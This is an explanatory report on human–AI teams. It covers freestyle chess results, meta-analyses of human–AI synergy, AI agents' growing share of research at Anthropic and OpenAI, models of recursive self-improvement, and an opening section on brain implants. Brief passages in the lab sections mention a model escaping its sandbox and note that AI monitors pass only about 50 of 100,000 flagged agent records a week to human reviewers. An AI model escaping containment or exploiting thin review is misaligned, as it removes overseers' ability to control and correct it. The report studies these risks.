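The result supports Kasparov's lesson less clearly than it seems. Both Hydra machines failed to reach the quarter-finals, but only one played alone, scoring 3½ out of 8. The other had a human operator and scored 4, and its team blamed new software that they had not fully tested. Cramton and Stephen were amateurs at chess, but they were probably among the most experienced people in the tournament at playing with engines, the skill that mattered most. Before the final, one of them told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess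 server.

If ZackS had a better process, it did not keep the team ahead for long. By July 2007 ZackS had played 65 rated freestyle games and was 33rd on the ranking list, 124 points behind one of the leading teams. Other players had presumably worked out similar methods. Hanson expected this kind of leak to keep competitors close together.

### Eight tournaments in three years

The 2005 event was the first of eight that the PAL Group ran with the German magazine Computerschach und Spiele (CSS). The table lists the champions of the first seven, taken mostly from the tournament history in ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008).

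| Final | Champion | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two American amateurs |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ | The PAL Group's owner, using Hydra |
| July 2006 | Rajlich | The programmer of the engine Rybka and his team |
| October 2006 | Xakru | Two Czech players |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | A Danish mathematician with no human teammates |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | The same programmer, with his wife |
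| September 2007 | Anson Williams | An experienced English freestyle player |

At the eighth event, in April 2008, neither Williams nor Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer, reached the final.

The organisers advised that a strong chess player with a weak computer and little experience of engines usually had no chance of a high place. They said a weak player with a powerful machine and a good opening book (a stored collection of opening moves) could win a prize with some luck. They thought an experienced team with powerful hardware had the best chance, so hardware still mattered even with a good process.

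Zor_champ's results suggest that human help may have improved Hydra's play. In 2005 the Hydra machine entered as Zor_champ played without human help and came 24th. In 2006 the PAL Group's owner used Hydra under the same name but chose the moves himself, and won. However, the machine or its software may have changed in between, and two tournaments are a small sample. Engines also did better in 2006, when the organisers cut the thinking time, and four of the eight finalists played without human help.

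The strongest engine to play alone was Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors. It won the main tournament in June 2007 against more than a hundred entries, but came only sixth out of ten in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, explains how it lost its first game. Its opponents steered the game into a sharp opening and played a move outside its stored book. Mission Control kept playing quickly when it needed a longer search, and its opponents launched an attack that depended on giving up a rook for a knight several moves later. An engine searches only a limited number of moves ahead, and by the time Mission Control's search reached the sacrifice, its position was already lost.

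Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who helped to organise the series, presented this game as a good example of what people add. But he also reported that the entry called Klosterfrau tied for second place, half a point behind the winner, although its human player took part in only two of its nine games. The engine played the other seven alone, using the player's opening book.

The organisers banned fully automatic play from the seventh event onwards, citing technical problems and saying that such play defeated the spirit of the contest. By then they regarded teams as considerably stronger than engines alone, but the ban removed the direct comparison that could have confirmed this.

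### How the advantage shrank

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared human–machine teams and engines playing alone by the quality of their moves instead of their results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which he updated after August 2013, covers 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by engines alone in the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer tournaments and half from long matches run by CEGT, an engine-testing group. Regan used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to judge all the moves.

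Regan ranked the performances by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move. Teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, when equal strength would have given them about half. He also ranked them by how much an average move worsened the position, and teams took slightly less than half of the top places. This was because of the engines in the CEGT matches, which had much more time to calculate than the freestyle teams. Another possible explanation is that people often helped to find the best move but made worse mistakes when they missed it. The study supports a real but not overwhelming team advantage before 2009.

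Engines could play alone again in the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a tournament with 30 invited entrants. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played 96 games against engines and won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%. But the teams had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%. That corresponds to a lead of roughly 30 rating points, which could easily be luck over 96 games.

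According to Nickel, people still contributed by deciding which positions deserved more time, comparing conflicting engine evaluations, and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. In one game, the player with Black trusted several engines that evaluated a position as a draw, although he had a winning queen check. One engine found the check in three minutes, and another needed 80 minutes to begin to recognise it. A more sceptical player might have kept looking. But people also made operating mistakes, used up time on the clock, and sometimes interrupted a search that would have found the right move.

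By 2017 people could add little to a chess engine's play. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a discussion among competitors, Ozymandias put the share of drawn games in that year's main freestyle tournament at 89%. It had been about 67% in 2014. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias thought that a person with an engine still played better than an engine alone, but by so little that the choice between them had become one of style. Another competitor, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that most wins came from errors in opening books or from playing a few weak entrants, and that with so many draws, a slip of the mouse or a lost connection could affect the standings more than good play. These are forum opinions, and one participant still claimed to find attacks that engines undervalued, but the draw rate makes it hard to believe that people improved the engines' play by much.

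Correspondence chess gives people more chance to contribute, because players have days for each move and its international federation allows engines. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, described his method. He played out an engine's plans, made it examine moves it had skipped, and kept notes on each type of move. He also searched opponents' old games for openings that nobody had properly tested. Morrow still used a computer from 2008, which suggests hardware mattered less than method at this slow pace.

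Even so, Morrow did not expect this kind of chess to last much longer, because draws were becoming more common and he thought a careful player would soon be able to avoid losing. Engines have improved since 2018, so the human contribution is probably smaller now. When nearly every game is a draw, it is also no longer possible to tell from the results whether a player contributed anything.

At tournament speed, the team advantage lasted about ten years after the first freestyle event. It shrank partly because computers took over what people had been good at. Ordinary computers came to play endgames almost without error, and Zipproth's software built opening books by calculation. People's mistakes and delays did not decrease in the same way. Chess also limits any advantage, because perfect play by both sides almost certainly leads to a draw, and a team cannot do better than that against an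 engine that never errs. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeated the lesson about process in the Harvard Business Review, but by then the tournament that inspired it was a poor guide to how teams would do against the best engines.

### What hundreds of experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces text or images, and used AI agents for almost all of the searching, reading and data extraction. Almost none of the experiments appear in both analyses.

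To combine scores from very different tasks, both meta-analyses use a measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, with a small correction for experiments with few participants:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (team average − comparison average) / standard deviation

N is the total number of participants in the two groups. Suppose 25 people working alone average 60 on a test, another 25 working with AI average 66, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations, and the correction factor is 0.984, so g is 0.59. A positive g means the team did better.

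Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, and synergy is its gain over the better of the person and the machine, so negative synergy doesn't mean the team did worse than both.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effect sizes | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effect sizes |
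| Synergy | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effect sizes | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

Each effect size is one comparison, and an experiment can yield several. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average person with AI above about 74% of people working alone, and a g of 0.53 puts them above about 70%. The synergy figure is lower in the update, but the intervals overlap too much for this to show that teams are getting worse.

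Most of these experiments cannot measure synergy, because only 54 of the 451 in the update tested the AI alone. Similarly, a company that compares its staff with and without an AI tool may find a large improvement without noticing that the tool would have done better unaided.

### Which teams did better

In the 2024 data, it mattered a great deal who was better at the task alone. When the person was, adding the AI produced synergy (g = 0.46). When the AI was, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks:

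| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is good at a task also knows when to distrust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good way to choose between their own judgement and the AI's.

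Early freestyle chess does not fit this pattern. Engines were much better than Cramton and Stephen, but the pair still did better than engines alone. They had practised for thousands of games, had several engines to compare, and could check a doubtful move by playing it out. Many of the experiments used crowdworkers, people recruited online for short paid tasks, who probably had much less practice with the AI. In the update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Perhaps people who are weaker than the AI can still help if they learn how it fails and can test its answers.

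The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 study, teams showed a loss when choosing from fixed options (g = −0.27). They appeared to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would do well on creative work, but the update, which covers only generative AI, still found an average loss across all tasks.

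Dividing the work between the person and the AI looks more promising. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain. In the update, which had more data, Vaccaro and colleagues found that division of labour was associated with both greater augmentation and better synergy scores. They caution that dividing the work may not have caused these better results, since they tested each feature separately and did not adjust for having tested many. Explanations from the AI were also associated with greater augmentation in the update, though they had made no significant difference in 2024.

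Vaccaro and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Augmentation was larger in small experiments than in big ones, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes, so the true benefit may be lower. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss in synergy from −0.35 to −0.20.

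The automation could also have introduced errors. An AI model from a different company checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. Vaccaro and colleagues also did their own checks, but describe them as too small to be a formal test. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of its experiments probably used AI models now well behind the frontier.

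### How a person can make a good AI worse

A simple calculation shows why augmentation is much easier than synergy. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews every answer and corrects 40% of the errors, which adds 4 right answers. If the person also overrules 6% of the right answers, the team loses 5.4 and scores 90 + 4 − 5.4 = 88.6%, below the AI's 90%. If the person overrules only 3%, the team loses 2.7 and scores 91.3%.

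If the same person would have scored 75% alone, both versions of the team show strong augmentation, but only the second shows synergy. Researchers who didn't also test the AI alone would count both as successes.

In general, if the AI is right with probability a, the person corrects a share c of its errors and overrules a share r of its right answers, the team's accuracy is

a(1 − r) + c(1 − a)

The team beats the AI as long as r is below c(1 − a)/a. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 4.4%. It falls quickly as the AI improves, even if the person stays just as good at finding errors.

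| AI's accuracy alone | Right answers gained per 100, if the person corrects 40% of errors | Highest overrule rate at which the team breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 17.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 10% |
| 90% | 4 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.4% |

The same thing happened in chess, where engines made fewer and fewer mistakes for humans to correct, while a single human mistake could still lose a game.

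The formula also gives limits for the bird and hotel experiments. In the bird experiment, the AI made 27 errors per 100 answers and the team scored 17 points higher, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overruled a right answer. In the hotel review experiment, the team scored 4 points below the AI's 73, so people must have overruled at least 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they also corrected any errors.

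Dividing the work can raise the team's score without making the person any better at reviewing. Suppose the AI can mark 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, these include 8 of its 10 errors, and the person reviews only those 20. Correcting 40% of the 8 errors gains 3.2 correct answers, and overruling 6% of the 12 right ones loses 0.7, so the team scores 92.5% instead of 88.6%. Even if the person overruled 20% of the right answers in this harder group, the team would score 90.8%. The benefit depends on the AI's ability to flag its likely errors, and would disappear if the errors were spread evenly across all the answers.

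### From fixed answers to open-ended research

Chess games have an undisputed winner, and most of the experiments have a score that everyone accepts. Research on new AI systems often has neither. Someone must decide which problem is worth working on, and may not learn for months whether the decision was good. The experiments do not measure skill at choosing questions, and an AI that answers assigned questions better than its human partner could still be worse at choosing them.

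The 2024 meta-analysis also excluded tasks that either the human or the AI could not attempt alone, because it needed a separate score for each. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some tasks may be possible only for the two together. A laboratory's most important work could be of this kind, and people would then contribute much more than the averages suggest.

Wrongly overruling the AI also has different consequences in research. In an experiment, someone who rejects the AI's right answer loses the point. A researcher who wrongly rejects an idea may be able to return to it later, or can test both ideas and keep whichever works. When testing is cheap, as with much computer code, how often people disagree with the AI matters less because they can use the test results to choose. When a single training run is very expensive, the researcher has to choose without testing everything, and the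 calculation above becomes more relevant.

Small differences in accuracy can also add up over a long project. If a project has 20 independent steps that must all go right, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it without an error 12% of the time. A team with 91.3% accuracy does so 16% of the time, and a team with 88.6% accuracy only 9%. These figures are too pessimistic for real projects, where people can go back and fix mistakes, but they show that a difference barely visible in a short experiment could matter a lot in research.

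Average accuracy may be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including people who lower the average can be worthwhile if they prevent rare and very damaging errors. For example, a reviewer who slightly slows a laboratory's progress but stops a model from escaping its sandbox might prevent a pause of several weeks.

In a race to transformative AI, speed matters as well as quality. Freestyle teams had to think and operate their machines on the same clock, which Nickel counted among their disadvantages. The problem would be worse in a laboratory whose AI agents produced results faster than its staff could read them. Reviewing everything would slow the work, so people would have to choose which results to check, or set the goals and leave most of the checking to other AI systems.

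Chess suggests that people can remain useful for some years after a machine surpasses them at a task, provided they know its weaknesses. It is a poor guide to how long they would remain useful in AI research, because research covers far more kinds of work than chess, but the AI may also improve much faster. Records of human–machine research inside AI companies are more relevant, though they lack experimental controls. If good teamwork gives one laboratory a lead, the lead will probably be temporary, because rivals can copy the method and better AI may make it unnecessary.

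## AI systems as researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both use large numbers of AI agents to develop their next models, so human–machine teams already build frontier AI. Both have published several figures on how much of the work the agents do, but it is harder to establish how much the agents speed up the research and how much it still depends on people.

### From Licklider to Vinge

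The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership of this kind in a 1960 article, "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as looking up information and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over the routine work while people set the goals and judged the results. He expected machines to outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and thought the partnership might last from 10 to 500 years.

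Two years later Engelbart, whose team later demonstrated the mouse, treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system that engineers could improve as a whole. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that people working closely with computers might become superhumanly intelligent, and that this was probably an easier route than building a machine intelligence that worked alone. Among other things, he suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments, which Kasparov tried five years later.

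### What the companies measure

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic executives have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

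In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

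Anthropic's models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard method. If the models overrate Claude's contribution, the true share is below 26%. The rise since February would be more reliable than the 26% figure if the models overrated Claude equally in both months.

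OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. But over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier for this analysis and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

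OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Writing code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown considerably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one team stopped the sessions to work on other improvements.

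### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic chooses the goal and the scoring method in advance.

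In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% is what the weak model achieves by itself and 100% is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97%. However, the agents worked a combined 800 hours, against perhaps 80 for two people in an ordinary week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

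Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. Its staff deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models might therefore be more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a researcher who is doing well.

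### Has the research sped up?

Until the autumn, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of AI R&D. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. In the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the estimate was 1.7 times.

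A newer outside estimate is slightly higher. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's partly because METR included models that Anthropic had finished training but not released.

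The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been catching up, since it had spent much of the previous year behind the leader. The index also covers mostly tasks whose answers are easy to check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which could explain why the two indices show different trends. He considers coding the more relevant skill for AI research.

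METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times from all factors together.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to these models. But they first appeared in 2024, and METR's slower baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the baseline should already include much of their effect.

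Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers go faster. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it an interest in how its progress looked. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's own figures, because METR is independent and had seen the redacted evidence. But researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

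Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, the figure in informal Slack polls was about 12 times for the best internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the Slack polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if every employee had judged correctly, the company would have sped up less than its staff did.

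### The bottleneck calculation

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If AI does a share s of the original work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a project used to need 100 days of work and AI can do 26 of them, the other 74 days remain even if AI does its part instantly. The project then goes only 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI instead does its part ten times faster, the project takes 76.6 days and the speed-up is 1.31.

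| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

To double its pace, a laboratory has to automate at least half of the work people originally did. Half is enough only if AI does that part instantly. If AI is four times as fast as people, the laboratory has to automate two-thirds.

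Anthropic's 26% covers only the work that Claude leads, and Claude also helps with most of the rest. The 26% therefore can't be used as s in the formula, where it would limit the speed-up from AI to 35%. Suppose AI does the 26% it leads ten times faster, assists with another 64%, and has no effect on the remaining 10%. The assisted work would need to go only about 1.4 times as fast for the overall speed-up to reach 1.7. So METR's estimate and Anthropic's index could both be right.

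Anthropic's share of code is just as unsuitable, because s in the formula is a share of the *time* people would have spent without AI. If a researcher used to spend half her week programming and an AI now writes all her code, the AI's share of the code is 100% but s is only 50%. Some AI work saves no time, because nobody would otherwise have done it. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of software error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably valuable, but they raise Claude's share of the work without saving Anthropic four years of staff time.

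Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, since it assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. When code takes less time to produce, researchers can test more ideas and spend less time choosing among them. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled an individual researcher's output. For instance, if each 1% of extra code raised research output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code would double output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. This argument relies on the extra code being about as useful as the code people wrote before.

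Both companies have already met new bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and an automated reviewer now reads every change before they merge it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had many more chips, so agents were not the only cause.

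### Whether the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a case where better AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. A laboratory whose pace doubles once and then stays level does not meet this definition.

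In their basic model, people and AI systems look for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find the next improvements. There is also a direct effect, which is often negative in practice, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if

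a + b × c > 1

Suppose existing algorithms become 1% better. This directly raises the output of new improvements by a% and raises capability by c%. Each 1% of extra capability raises the output of improvements by another b%, so the total rise is a + bc percent. If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8%, and growth slows down unless the developer keeps adding people or chips. If b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1%, and growth speeds up even without adding either. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1.

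Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point of capability on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over a year at 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point makes researchers about 3.6 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes them about 8 times as productive. The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, which tend to be too high, so the true figure may be further below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

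This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which came out seven weeks later. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout the period METR studied, so its research could speed up even with a loop too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model like an epidemiologist's. In it, a "reproduction number" above 1 means that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. A developer could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, and could also make rapid progress without reaching it. Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile made much the same point, but he had no data from a real laboratory.

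A shortage of any one input could stop the loop. AI systems might lack the judgement to choose good experiments, or a laboratory might run out of useful data or of chips for testing its agents' ideas. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

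### Compute, models and staff

How much a developer gains from automation, compared with other developers, depends on what limits its research. The table uses Amdahl's law to show what happens at three hypothetical laboratories if one part of the team doubles its speed. A laboratory can speed up its AI systems with more compute or a better model, but it needs better researchers or better management to speed up the human part.

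| Share of the work that AI does | AI's speed compared with people | Speed-up now | If AI gets twice as fast | If people get twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 times | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 | 200 | 100 |

While AI systems are only a few times faster than people, a developer gains more by improving them than by hiring better staff. Once they are very fast but still depend on people for a tenth of the work, excellent staff are worth more than extra chips. Staff lose that advantage when AI can do everything. Automation could therefore make the best researchers more valuable than ever for a while, which may be one reason companies compete so hard to hire them.

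The calculation leaves out the time that experiments take to run. A new idea for training a large model often needs a large test, which neither researchers nor agents can run without enough chips. Agents also need compute to operate. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. A university could hardly afford this much computing for a whole department.

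In August, new security rules for OpenAI's Astra models cut the computing used for one type of research on those models by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for experiments on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which gives some idea of how scarce compute is.

Having the best model also helps, particularly if the developer keeps it private. The October estimate of a 12-fold gain referred to an internal Anthropic model that no rival could use. But the lead may be small. Suppose two firms start at the same level, and the one with better AI assistance then improves at twice the old pace while the other improves at 1.5 times. After six months, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace and its rival nine months' worth. The rival then needs two more months to reach the leader's current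 level, only slightly longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays at the top of the ECI. The gap would become decisive only if the difference in pace lasted for years or kept widening.

Automation also weakens the link between a laboratory's capability and the size of its staff. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, nearly six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. If that happens, a very small team could be first to produce transformative AI. But it would need as many chips as a large firm, so it would probably have to be rich, belong to a larger company or have state backing. The advantage seems likely to move towards whoever controls the most compute, with staff quality deciding between developers that have similar amounts.

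### When people would stop contributing

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), a computer scientist who built some of the earliest robot scientists, distinguishes three kinds of system. An assistant helps with parts of research under close direction, while an agentic system plans and carries out a series of computational steps. An AI Scientist also forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its beliefs in light of the results. King is writing about natural science, but his categories fit AI laboratories fairly well. OpenAI's intern is an agentic system. Its planned successor, an "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028, would be closer to an AI Scientist because it would set its own research questions and need less supervision (Fortune, 2026).

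A machine can carry out a whole cycle of research and still depend on people to choose the subject. King's robot Adam chose, ran and interpreted its own experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s, but it could not have decided to study something else. King thinks people are still better at recognising which questions are important rather than just easy to answer, and Anthropic says much the same of its own staff. Anthropic adds that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, work that it says Claude now does well. On that view, AI research could become almost entirely automatic long before an AI system has an original idea.

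Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. AI systems would have to go from leading about a quarter of the work to doing all of it, including the tenth in which they were not even collaborating in August. The share of the work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that rate, it would not lead everything until early 2028, and people would still be supervising it. A faster rise is plausible, because the share was close to zero in February, but the rise could also slow down, because the last few tasks are often the hardest to automate.

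In practice, humans might stop being part of the team earlier than this, through inattention. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks by other AI systems, and passes only about 50 to human reviewers. If people review very little of the work and approve nearly all of what they review, they have little influence on the outcome, even if they are still formally in charge. A laboratory could prevent this by requiring people to understand and approve each major step, but that would give a less careful rival an advantage.

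In a fully automated laboratory, a company or government would still have to pay for the data centre and decide whether to start the next training run. It would count as the producer of the resulting system, even though none of its employees had worked out how to build it.

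## Neuralink and other brain–computer interfaces

Some people hope to keep humans useful for longer by connecting their brains to computers. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 largely for this reason, and OpenAI has invested in a rival, Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. Enthusiasts for brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) often treat three claims as one: that the devices restore abilities lost to injury or disease, could make healthy people more capable, and could help to build transformative AI. By late 2026 there was good evidence that BCIs restore lost abilities, hardly any that they improve healthy people, and none that they had contributed to frontier AI.

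### How an implant works

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuralink's N1 implant detects spikes with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The rest of the implant sits in the skull and transmits the data wirelessly.

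A program called a decoder then turns the spikes into commands. Suppose one neuron fires faster when the user tries to move a hand to the right, and another when the user tries to move it to the left. A very simple decoder could move the cursor to the right at a speed of

v = k(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two firing rates and k is a constant. A real decoder combines signals from hundreds of electrodes. It learns how much weight to give each one during calibration, when the user tries to follow targets whose positions the computer already knows.

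Speech decoders use signals that the brain sends towards the tongue and larynx. The software matches these signals to phonemes, the smallest units of sound in a language, and assembles them into words. The user has to deliberately try to speak. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains that the implant cannot pick up passing thoughts or memories.

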